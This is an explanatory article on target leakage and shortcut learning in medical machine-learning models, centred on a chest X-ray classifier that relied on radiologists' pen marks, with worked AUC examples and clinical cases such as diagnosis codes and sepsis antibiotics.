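# Target leakage in machine learning: how a model can pass its test by reading pen marks on X-rays, and how to find out

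## The pen-mark case and the terms needed to follow it

Target leakage occurs when a machine-learning model receives information about the answer during development that it will not legitimately have in use. Such a model can score very well in testing and then do badly at the job it was built for. In one example from radiology, the output of a model that predicted diseases from chest X-rays turned out to depend, to some unknown degree, on pen marks that radiologists had left on the images.

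### How developers train and score a classifier

The X-ray model was a classifier, a program that takes an input, here an image, and returns a score for each of several possible answers, here diseases. It learns the rule for turning images into scores from examples, rather than having a programmer write it. Developers collect images for which the answer is already known, attach that answer to each image as its label ("pneumonia" or "no finding", for example), and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores fit the labels. Anything in the image that improves the fit can become part of the rule, whether it is lung tissue or a pen mark.

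A model can fit its training images by memorising them, so its score on those images means little. Developers therefore split their collection into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model, the validation set to choose between versions of it (how long to train, which design to keep), and the test set only at the end, to get the score they publish. A held-out test set here is a set of examples taken from the same collection as the training data and used only for scoring. When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead. They split the collection into, for instance, five parts, train five models, each on a different four of the parts, score each model on the part it did not train on, and average the results.

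The US National Cancer Institute distributes a large collection of chest X-rays already split into training and test sets. The X-rays come from the PLCO trial, which screened people for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. According to the institute's *Images* page, the standard selection holds about 89,000 X-rays from 25,000 participants. Six batches are for training and six for testing, with the cancer cases and controls spread equally across the two halves. A smaller set has 374 images from people whose cancer was found within a year of the X-ray, and 5,610 control images, fifteen for each of the 374.

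On that smaller set, a classifier that answered "no cancer" every time would be right on about 94% of the images but never find a tumour. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is therefore a poor measure when disease is rare. Medical researchers instead report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. The classifier that always answers "no cancer" has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

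Both figures depend on a threshold. The model returns a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

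AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5.

In an invented example, radiologists have marked 90% of the diseased images in a collection and 1% of the healthy ones. A model only detects ink, and gives every marked image one score and every unmarked image a lower one. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%. A diseased image outscores a healthy one when only the diseased image has a mark, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The two tie when both have marks or neither does, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.891 + 0.054 = 0.945, which many developers would consider a good result for a model that had learned to detect disease. On images without marks, every case would get the same lower score, so the AUC would fall to 0.5 and the model would flag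 nobody.

A pen mark is an artefact, which is something in the data that is not part of what the doctor is diagnosing. Side markers and scanner borders are also artefacts. The rule "ink means disease" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the development data but relies on an artefact or another unstable cue.

### The case as Google Cloud told it

In November 2019 Google Cloud launched AI Explanations. The launch announcement, *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019), described it as a set of tools that quantify how much each factor in the data contributed to a model's output. The company also published a manual, the *AI Explanations Whitepaper*. *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit* (Smolaks, 2019) described the manual as a 27-page document on methods and appropriate uses, written mainly for model developers and data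 scientists. The pen-mark case appears in it under the heading "Detecting Data Issues". Google Cloud still gives the whitepaper's address on its documentation page about the product's limitations.

A model that predicted diseases from chest X-rays did almost too well on held-out images. Its developers produced a heat map, a picture of how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output according to an attribution method. The highlighted pixels clustered in an odd region, where people found radiologists' pen marks when they looked closely. The images the model would receive in use would not have these marks, so Google Cloud expected it to do much worse on them.

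The pen marks are target leakage, and more than untidy data, because they record the diagnosis. A radiologist draws on the image after looking at it and deciding that something is wrong. A model meant to help with the diagnosis has to work earlier, on an image that nobody has read yet.

### How much weight the case can bear

The pen-mark case shows less than its popularity as an example might suggest. The whitepaper is a product document that uses the case to show customers what a heat map is good for. Google Cloud names no dataset, gives no score for the model and reports no test with the marks removed. It describes the model as not deployed, so the drop in performance is a prediction. That prediction is reasonable if the model relied mostly on the marks, but readers can't tell from the passage whether it did. A model that used the ink a little and the lungs a lot could produce a striking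 heat map on some images and lose only a few points without the ink. Google Cloud itself warns in *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, mentioned above, that each attribution concerns one example and might not reflect the model's overall behaviour.

*Explainable AI in Industry*, a conference tutorial given a few months later by Lecue, Gade and colleagues (2020), included what seems to be the same example. On a slide headed "Detecting a data issue", they described a deep network that predicted various diseases from chest X-rays. The attributions fell on the radiologist's markings and missed the pathology. The slide adds the name of the attribution method, integrated gradients, but gives no figures. The presenters went no further than the location of the attributions in this example. In the one just before it, about a network for predicting whether a molecule binds to a site on DNA, strange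 attributions had led to the discovery of a fault in the architecture that kept information about chemical bonds from affecting the prediction at all.

The fullest account is in the introduction to O'Reilly's *Explainable AI for Practitioners*, written by people who had worked on Explainable AI for Google Cloud, and it disagrees with the whitepaper. It dates the model to 2018 and treats the failure as an established fact. The model did very well in testing but terribly in a hospital, and the researchers spent months looking for the reason. They had already removed text labels from the images and properly separated their training, validation and test data. Then one of them applied integrated gradients, and scattered red pixels appeared at the lower left of an X-ray, over what looked like faint scratches but were a radiologist's pen marks. In the hospital, the model received the raw image before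 any radiologist could have written on it. The team built a new dataset without annotations, and the new model was not noticeably worse in training than the old one and did better in real use.

If the book's account is right, it is a better case than the whitepaper's because it includes an observed failure and a repair that worked. But the order of events differs. In the whitepaper, a suspiciously good score comes before the heat map and the failure has not yet happened, while in the book, months of failure come before the heat map. Both could be true if the team had tried the model on hospital images without ever putting it into service, though neither version describes such a trial. The book may well have been written by people who knew those involved, but the story is the opening anecdote of a book about explanation methods, and it comes with no figures or source. The whitepaper's version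 is safer to repeat because it is closer to the events and claims less. The hospital failure and the successful rebuild remain unconfirmed.

The training data remain unidentified, so no outsider can count how many diseased and healthy images had pen marks, or retrain the model on images without them. The book offers one lead, a footnote to an X-ray figure that credits the National Cancer Institute for access to data from the PLCO trial. This could mean that the model trained on PLCO images, but the institute's register of approved research lists a Google project, *Using PLCO Chest X-Ray data to train medical imaging models* (2020), that was approved on 12 May 2020, half a year after the whitepaper. Another team at Google may have had the images earlier, or the footnote may cover only the pictures printed in the book. The institute also describes its files as "raw images (unmasked, unannotated,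 etc.)", which is hard to reconcile with pen marks unless the phrase means only that nobody added anything digitally after scanning.

The pen-mark case helps explain how target leakage works, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Estimating that requires studies with a named dataset and published scores.

### How pen marks get into image files

For most of the history of radiology, doctors read X-rays as sheets of film on a lit panel. To point something out to a colleague, a doctor could circle it with a grease pencil, which writes on film and wipes off. If nobody wiped the mark off before the film was scanned, it became part of the digital image, as ordinary pixels with no separate record that it was there. Film archives converted this way can be large. The National Cancer Institute began digitizing the PLCO trial's screening films in 2006 and, according to one of its pages, copied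 about 189,000 of roughly 237,000 X-rays. The institute does not report pen marks on them. Such marks can also be faint. In the O'Reilly account, a person could barely see them even after the heat map had shown where to look, and somebody paging through thousands of thumbnails would have had little chance of noticing them.

X-rays that were digital from the start can pick up marks too. When a radiologist draws an arrow or a circle in the viewing software, the software may keep the drawing in a separate layer over the image, leaving the pixels underneath unchanged. If someone exports the image with that layer switched on, or takes a screenshot, the drawing permanently replaces the pixels beneath it in the resulting picture. People in the field call such an annotation "burned in".

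Some good reasons to draw on images come from AI research itself. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a commercial tool for adults on X-rays of children. A chest radiologist with ten years' experience reviewed every X-ray, recorded which of seven findings were present, including nodules, pleural effusion and pneumothorax, and annotated them in the image. The researchers wanted a reference for checking the tool's output, and the annotations did no harm for that purpose. A later team that wanted to train a model on the same X-rays would have to find out whether the annotations were in a separate layer or in the pixels, and which copy of each file it had received.

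## Deciding which information the model may use

Whether a pen mark on an X-ray counts as target leakage depends on when the model will receive the image. Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort new X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. That model will receive unmarked images, so the marks in its training data are leakage. Researchers could use the same training images for a model that searches the hospital's archive for past cases of pneumonia. That model will receive images years after the diagnosis, with the marks still on them, so it may as well use them. Anyone who checks a model therefore has to begin by establishing the moment of prediction, meaning when in a patient's care the model will run, and which decision its answer should help with.

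### Two questions to ask of each input

An input, or feature, is anything the model receives about a case, such as an image, an age, a laboratory value or a list of drugs. After fixing the moment of prediction, the checker asks whether each input exists at that moment and whether it came from someone who already knew or suspected the answer.

A model that sorts new X-rays can use the patient's age, which is known before the model runs and isn't derived from the diagnosis. It can't use the radiologist's report, which hasn't been written yet. The form requesting the X-ray is available, but a doctor who wrote "pneumonia?" on it already suspected the diagnosis, and a model that uses the form may do little more than repeat her suspicion.

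Images are harder to examine in this way than tables because a single picture contains so much. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, asked researchers to argue that every feature in a model is legitimate, and allowed one argument to cover a whole set of features, such as a person's location history. A developer who applied this carelessly to X-rays could overlook the pen marks, arguing that all the pixels are legitimate because the machine produces them before any radiologist looks. That is true of a digital file straight from the machine, but not of a film that a radiologist wrote on and a technician scanned ten years later. A sound argument has to follow the image from the X-ray room to the training folder and account for every person and program that could have changed it.

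### What the literature means by leakage

The standard definition of leakage also depends on what the model is for. In *Leakage in Data Mining*, a 2011 conference paper, Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich described leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the answer the model has to predict) that should not legitimately be available. Deciding what is legitimate requires a stated goal, and the longer journal version by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), *Leakage in data mining*, starts from the definition of modelling goals. They thought earlier accounts were too narrow to cover complex cases, such as those where the examples are not independent of one another.

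To avoid leakage, Kaufman and colleagues recommended a way of managing the data followed by what they called a "learn-predict separation". A hospital team might apply this idea by recording the time and origin of each item as it arrives, then building each training example only from items that a clinician could legitimately have had when making that prediction. The 2012 article also offered ways to detect leakage for modellers who had no control over how the data were collected, such as those who download a public set of X-rays.

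The crudest form of leakage is accidentally leaving the target itself among the inputs, which UCSB Library's *Data leakage* gives as its extreme example. Leakage is less obvious when the label was calculated from the inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* audited autism screening models on data from two short questionnaires, where a scoring rule had turned the answers into the label. A model given the answers needs only to recover that rule. When the models had demographic information but not the answers, three quite different families of model scored within 0.04 AUC of one another, which suggests that the inputs, not the choice of model, limited performance.

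Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into three classes:

- **No clean separation of training and test data.** Researchers may have no test set at all, prepare the two sets together, choose features by looking at both, or leave duplicates across the split.
- **Illegitimate features.** The model receives something it should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer.
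- **A test set that does not represent the cases of interest.** It may predate the training data, share patients with it, or come from an unrepresentative sample.

The pen mark is most obviously an illegitimate feature, but it also makes the test set unrepresentative, since the test images have ink on them and the images in use will not. Kapoor and Narayanan count eight types of leakage: four kinds of faulty separation, three kinds of unrepresentative test set, and illegitimate features as a single type. They leave illegitimate features undivided because deciding what is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem. A general-purpose program can look for duplicate files, but recognising the pen mark as leakage takes someone who knows that radiologists at one hospital circled tumours in grease pencil.

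### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting a total of 294 studies. The preprint, a year earlier, listed 329 affected studies. Their later Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which they last updated in May 2024, lists 41 papers covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

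These figures are little help in estimating how often a model has a problem like the pen marks. Only seven of the 41 papers on the later list report illegitimate features, and most of the rest concern faulty splits or faulty preparation of the data. A single review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 studies, almost a quarter. The counts also depend on judgement. The preprint counts all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the later list counts 16. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. That is reasonable, but nobody can turn the total into a rate, since the reviews are not a representative sample of published models.

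In a preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed twelve studies that predicted civil wars and had shared their complete code and data. Four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method, and all four contained leakage. One had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs and reached nearly perfect accuracy. In another, the complex model's advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 after correction. None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers, so the two researchers proposed a "model info sheet" for developers to complete, which has 21 questions in the published version. They acknowledged that a false answer could still go unnoticed, but it would at least give a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

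### Four things a model can use in a chest X-ray

Sketching how an input came to be associated with the diagnosis makes it easier to tell who produced the input. In the table, an arrow means "causes". An opacity is a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark, and a chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to remove air or fluid that has collected around the lung.

| In the image | How it comes to go with the label | On a new patient's first X-ray |
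|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | disease → opacity | Present |
| Pen mark | disease → opacity → radiologist's diagnosis → mark | Absent |
| Chest drain | disease → doctor's diagnosis → treatment → drain | Usually absent |
| Look of a particular hospital's images | hospital → look of the image; hospital → share of patients with the disease | Present, but its link with disease may differ |

The opacity is what the model should use. The disease causes it directly, and it is there whether or not anyone has noticed it.

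A pen mark on an X-ray reflects a radiologist's judgement. The label often reflects the same judgement, because developers take many labels from radiologists' reports. If the radiologist mistook a harmless shadow for a tumour and circled it, a label taken from the radiologist's report will be wrong too. A model that relies on the mark will then be scored as correct for repeating the mistake.

The drain is part of the treatment for a collapsed lung, so a patient's first X-ray normally doesn't show one. An X-ray taken the next morning does, and the model would receive that same image in use, so a check on timing alone would not rule the drain out. But the drain gives the doctors no new information, since one of them put it in. Subgroup tests can measure how much drains affect the scores of real models.

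The hospital is a confounder, a factor related to both the image's appearance and the label. Neither question rules it out, because its influence does not pass through anyone's diagnosis of the individual patient and the hospital's style of image is available at the moment of prediction. The same is true of some identification numbers. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, describe a textbook case in which patients from one hospital have similar numbers, and a model learns that numbers from cancer hospitals go with cancer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a variant that is easier to exclude, because a real patient would arrive without any such number. In that variant, the people assembling a dataset collect mostly positive and mostly negative cases from separate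 sources and number them source by source, so early numbers tend to belong to positive cases. A hospital effect that persists in use calls for testing the model elsewhere, because nobody can identify it just by inspecting the list of inputs.

### Drugs that reveal the diagnosis

Leakage also occurs in patient records, where it is easier to spot than in images because each input has a name. Ye and colleagues trained a model on statewide health records to predict who would develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within a year. It reached an AUC of 0.870 on data from the following year. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues looked at an appendix ranking the model's most important inputs and found that five of the top six were common drugs for high blood pressure, including lisinopril and amlodipine.

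A patient's list of prescriptions is available when the model makes its prediction, but doctors usually prescribe blood pressure drugs to people who already have hypertension. The model could therefore score well by finding patients whose doctors had diagnosed the condition but not yet recorded it. Such a model might help a clerk complete the records, but it would do little for a doctor who wanted to prevent new cases.

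How much of the 0.870 came from the drugs is still unknown. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did not retrain the model without them, and asked Ye's team to publish the corrected figure. Some patients also take these drugs for heart or kidney disease, so a prescription is strong evidence of hypertension but not proof.

The critics did measure the effect of an illegitimate input in another dataset. They predicted which patients with COVID-19 would enter intensive care, first with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and then without it. Patients usually go on a ventilator after they enter intensive care, so the input came too late to be legitimate. Without it, AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and precision, the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. An AUC of 0.76 doesn't look too good to be true, so a reviewer who investigates only spectacular scores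 will miss cases like this.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues also said that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that people need an account of how the predictors affect the outcome over time. This seems to conflict with the detection methods in the 2012 article and with their own use of an importance ranking. The two positions are compatible if a ranking is only a reason to investigate. Someone may notice lisinopril because of the ranking, but they still have to know what doctors prescribe it for.

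### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Hospitals classify each patient's diagnoses with standard codes, mainly for billing. Staff finalize these codes only after the patient has left or died, though the codes look like ordinary medical facts about the admission. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how this timing affects models that predict death during the same hospital stay. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. About 2% of the admissions ended in death.

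The researchers trained three types of model on the codes alone, with no vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used the same data and much more of the record. The codes that the models relied on included those for brain death, cardiac arrest, palliative care and "do not resuscitate" status. The researchers had split the admissions by date and removed from the test set anyone who also appeared in the training set. This did not prevent the leakage, because the test patients' codes had also been recorded after discharge.

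Ramadan and colleagues use an imagined patient to show how a code can reveal the outcome. The patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Over the next days, doctors find appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, the heart stops, and the patient dies. A model trained on the final codes receives this whole sequence at once, although only the abdominal pain was known on the first day.

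They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with those cited most per year. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. The researchers suspect that studies on private data do no better, but they have no evidence on this.

The codes alone were enough to produce an impressive score, but the experiment did not measure how much they raised the scores of the 37 published models, which also had other inputs. Some of the 0.97 is legitimate, because doctors would have known about many chronic conditions, such as diabetes, on the day of admission. The experiment did not separate the codes for these conditions from codes like the one for brain death.

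Sorting the codes by date can be difficult. American hospitals flag each diagnosis that was present on admission, but staff assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. The flag therefore also reflects hindsight and may not show what was known at admission. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers fix the moment of prediction in advance, use the time when the record system stored each item, and publish a short statement of where each type of variable came from and when it became available. X-ray files pose a similar problem, because the date on a scanned film is normally the date of the exposure and would not show that a radiologist wrote on the film a day later.

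### Sepsis, before and after the doctors act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and every hour of warning can matter. Doctors often suspect it and start treating it before the record meets the formal definition. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the training examples can include the start of antibiotics, which reveals the condition.

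An invented hospital shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors start antibiotics early for 80 of these 100, and also for 45 of the 900 other patients. A model that does nothing but look for antibiotics flags 80% of the sepsis cases and leaves 95% of the others alone. Its AUC, counting ties as half, is

0.8 × 0.95 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.875.

When the same model is scored only on what the record held before the first dose, it has no useful information to predict from, and its AUC is 0.5. All 80 correct alarms came after a doctor had already decided to treat. A developer who reports only a score over the whole stay therefore leaves out the score that matters more for a warning system, the one from before the doctors act.

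A careless cut-off introduces leakage of its own. The same article on transporting clinical models describes datasets in which the records of sepsis patients stop at the onset of sepsis, while those of other patients run to the end of their stay. A model can then learn that a long stay, or an event typical of the last days such as coming off a ventilator, is a sign that the patient does not have sepsis. An evaluation that stops at the first antibiotic needs a comparable stopping point for patients who never received any. It also loses information about patients whom doctors treated on arrival, so the remaining cases may be unusually hard, which can partly explain a fall in the score.

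### When a doctor's test order is available but unhelpful

Developers often follow the "no time machine" rule, which forbids any input from after the moment of prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this rule is too simple for clinical models, and proposes considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. Test orders are a good example of inputs that need this closer consideration.

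Say a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The model runs at five past ten. The order is already in the record, and patients with such orders have sepsis more often than others, so the model raises an alarm. The alarm goes to the doctor who placed the order, who already suspected sepsis and learns nothing from it. On paper, the model has still made a correct early prediction, perhaps a day before the laboratory confirms it.

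Banning test orders from every model would be too strict. Whether a model may use them depends on who receives the prediction and what that person already knows. A manager estimating how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tonight does not know what each doctor suspects, so the orders are useful and legitimate information for her. Even the doctor could benefit if the model identified which of her many patients with a pending blood culture were most likely to have sepsis.

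A direct way to check whether the model relies on doctors' orders is to score it separately on patients with an order and patients without one. Among patients who all have an order, its presence can't separate the sick from the healthy, so an AUC above 0.5 must come from something else. The score among patients without an order shows whether the model finds cases the doctors missed. If the model does well over all patients but poorly within both groups, it has mostly learned to recognise which patients the doctors suspected were ill.

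Deleting the column of orders may not be enough, because a laboratory value exists only if someone asked for the test. A model can therefore use a missing result as a sign that the doctor was not worried. Diagnosis codes may also reflect what doctors were paying attention to. In Ramadan and colleagues' study, one model gave considerable weight to a code for superficial injury to the cornea, the surface of the eye, although such an injury hardly seems relevant to dying in hospital. The researchers guess that staff who take the time to record a scratched eye are probably looking after a stable patient.

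### Leakage or shortcut

Writers use both "leakage" and "shortcut learning" for cases like the pen mark. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, the documentation of a tool for checking datasets, treats on-screen markers that appear once an operator has fixed on a target as illegitimate features, a form of leakage. The Statistics.com article *controlling leaks* applies the word to rulers that doctors placed beside suspicious moles before photographing them, so that the ruler in effect records the doctor's opinion. The article gives no source for the story. Ramadan and colleagues use "shortcut learning" more broadly, for any case where a model scores well by relying on unintended features, but focus on leakage over time.

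The argument for calling a pen mark "leakage" is that the mark records a diagnosis, unlike a scanner border that happens to be more common among sick patients. The term also makes clear that the test score is suspect even before anyone has studied the model.

Those who prefer the term "shortcut" can reply that the model received only the image, as intended, and that the ink did harm only if training produced a rule that used it. They might add that "leakage" makes many developers think of a faulty split between training and test data. The team in the O'Reilly account had split its data properly, so a colleague who heard "leakage" might have wasted a week rechecking the split.

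Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. This covers models that pick up on which hospital an X-ray came from as well as those that read pen marks, and they acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. The broad definition suits a survey of inflated scores, because the inflation is the same whatever its cause. It is less useful for repairing a model, because a team can often replace marked images with clean copies, but every X-ray has to come from some hospital.

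In practice, it helps to distinguish leakage, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is in the model. Either can occur without the other. A model trained on marked images may ignore the ink, and a model trained on unmarked images may still rely on the scanner border. A team that finds ink only a radiologist could have added has enough reason to replace the images in both the training and test sets, even without proof that the model used the ink. To find out whether an existing model is safe to keep, the team has to test the model itself, because the presence of ink in the files doesn't show whether the model relies on it.

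## Why training learns the artefact and a held-out test does not show it

Ordinary training pushes a model towards any cue that is informative and easy to pick up. Pen marks can be such a cue, though their presence in the training images doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. Testing the model on held-out images from the same collection doesn't reveal whether it relies on the marks, because they are just as informative there.

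### How ink lowers the loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

In an invented collection of X-rays, 20% of the patients are ill, and radiologists have marked 90% of the ill patients' images and 5% of the healthy patients' images. If a model has learned only how common the illness is, its best prediction is a 20% chance of illness for every patient, which gives an average loss of 0.50. However, 82% of the marked images belong to ill patients, compared with 2.6% of the unmarked ones. A model that has learned to detect ink can predict these two probabilities instead, which lowers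 the average loss to 0.20. Detecting the marks therefore removes about 60% of the loss before the model has learned anything about lungs.

Gradient descent, the training procedure, makes many small changes to the model's internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at that moment. With cross-entropy loss, each image's influence on a change is proportional to the gap between the model's probability and the correct answer. If the model gives an ill patient a 20% probability of illness, the gap is 0.8. Once the model has learned to use the ink, it gives the same patient, if marked, a probability of 82%, and the gap shrinks to 0.18. Nine tenths of the ill patients are marked, so their images now have less than a quarter of their earlier influence on how the model learns to recognise a diseased lung. Images of ill patients without marks still have a large influence individually,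 but they make up only 2% of the collection.

This effect is called *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting with two classes, two linked features of unequal strength and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

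The researchers also showed this effect with points on a plane. A small network had to separate two classes that differed along both the horizontal and vertical axes. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal axis alone was just enough to separate the classes, the network stopped using the vertical one. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did several standard remedies for overfitting or a different network design.

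Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow shows the best move in every position. A network can get every position right by learning to follow the arrows, after which the loss provides almost no gradient for learning chess. In their view, the harm is that the network never learns chess, not that it learns the arrows. Likewise, a model that used pen marks but had also learned to read lungs would still be of some use on an unmarked image.

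### Experiments with easy and difficult cues

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data indicated which of these rules the researchers wanted.

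That network was a simple type that treats each position in the image separately. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Most X-ray models of the past decade are convolutional, so they are less likely to rely on location alone. However, a small filter can detect a pen stroke wherever it appears.

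An easy cue can completely displace a difficult one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built 50,000 training images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. They trained four well-known network designs on these images, then replaced one half at random to see which the networks were using. Scores didn't change when the photographs were random, but fell to chance when the digits were. One of the four designs reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn.

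Shah and colleagues found that a network can rely on an easy cue even when it is less reliable than the others. In their artificial dataset, a single cut-off on one number gave the right answer 95% of the time. Each of the other useful numbers could give the right answer every time, but only with six cut-offs, because the two classes alternated in seven bands. The networks relied only on the easy number and scored about 95%, and searching over training settings, such as step size, did not help. Without that number, the same networks reached 100%.

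*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square of varying sizes, and the colour of each shape gave information about the label. A standard image network relied on the larger shape more than an optimal classifier would have, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. In another experiment, networks were trained to classify birds in photographs where the background was correlated with the type of bird. Removing the background's colour, or patches of the background, made the networks better at recognising birds whose background did not match their type.

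Their mathematical analysis found this bias in a simple nonlinear network but not in a linear one, which only adds up weighted inputs. In their experiments, deeper networks were more biased, so replacing a small network with a more powerful one does not protect against it.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut agreed with the true label and found that closer agreement made the shortcut more available to the network. If this holds for X-rays, pen marks are both more informative and quicker to learn when a hospital's radiologists mark nearly every tumour. The paper's measure of availability could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one, so finding the ink does not rule out other artefacts.

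### Do these results apply to pen marks?

Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers designed to have one easy cue and one difficult one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work on simplicity used partly artificial images because features are easier to define in them. Hermann and colleagues mostly made a cue more available by making it larger or stronger. A pen mark covers very little of an X-ray, and in the O'Reilly account it was hardly visible, so by that standard it should be less available than a large opacity.

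On the other hand, a pen stroke looks much the same on every image, while a model has to distinguish an opacity from ribs, blood vessels and the heart. A mark's small size doesn't always stop a model from using it either. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks whose decisions depended on a single pixel. Ink is probably an easy cue for an X-ray model, but none of these experiments tested this.

A model may also learn an artefact because it carries information that the rest of the image lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink around suspicious moles. The doctors who drew on the skin may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink adds information, and the best possible classifier for that data has to use it. Even a training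 method with no preference for easy cues would therefore learn to use the ink. A preference for easy cues can make the model rely on the ink too much and learn too little about the disease.

Collecting more images from the same source does not help much. Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts persist in very large datasets. Ten times as many films from the same hospital would contain ten times as many pen marks, and the marks would be just as informative.

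### What a held-out score estimates

A test set drawn at random from the collection estimates how well the model does on images produced by the same process, which includes the hospital's patients and machines and its radiologists' habit of drawing on films. It does not estimate how well the model will do in use if a different process produces those images. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on future data from the same distribution. A model that reads pen marks satisfies that contract, since it will do as well as the test predicted on further images that radiologists have marked in the same way.

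The difference between the test score and the score in use has two parts:

test score − score in use = (test score − score under P) + (score under P − score under Q)

The first bracket comes from chance in which images were sampled, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test images. The second bracket doesn't depend on the number of images, so a larger test set drawn from P can't reduce it.

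The invented collection puts numbers on both. Suppose a model reads only the mark, and flags every marked image. It is right about the 90% of ill patients who have marks and the 95% of healthy patients who don't, so its accuracy is

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94.

Its AUC, counting ties as half, is

0.90 × 0.95 + ½ × (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.925.

In use, no image has a mark and the model flags nobody.

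| | Held-out test images (P) | Unmarked images in use (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is about 93.5% to 94.5%. With a million images, it would be about 93.95% to 94.05%. Both intervals are centred on 94%, but the accuracy in use is 14 points lower.

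Even the 80% is only the share of patients who are healthy. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could keep using such a model for some time.

The test set does contain some evidence of the problem. Of its 10,000 images, about 200 come from ill patients without marks, and the model misses all of them, but this lowers its accuracy by only two percentage points. Pezeshki and colleagues report a real case in which average accuracy hid this kind of failure. They trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network was right on 94.6% of the test images overall, but on only 40.4% of those showing blond men, the group where it did worst.

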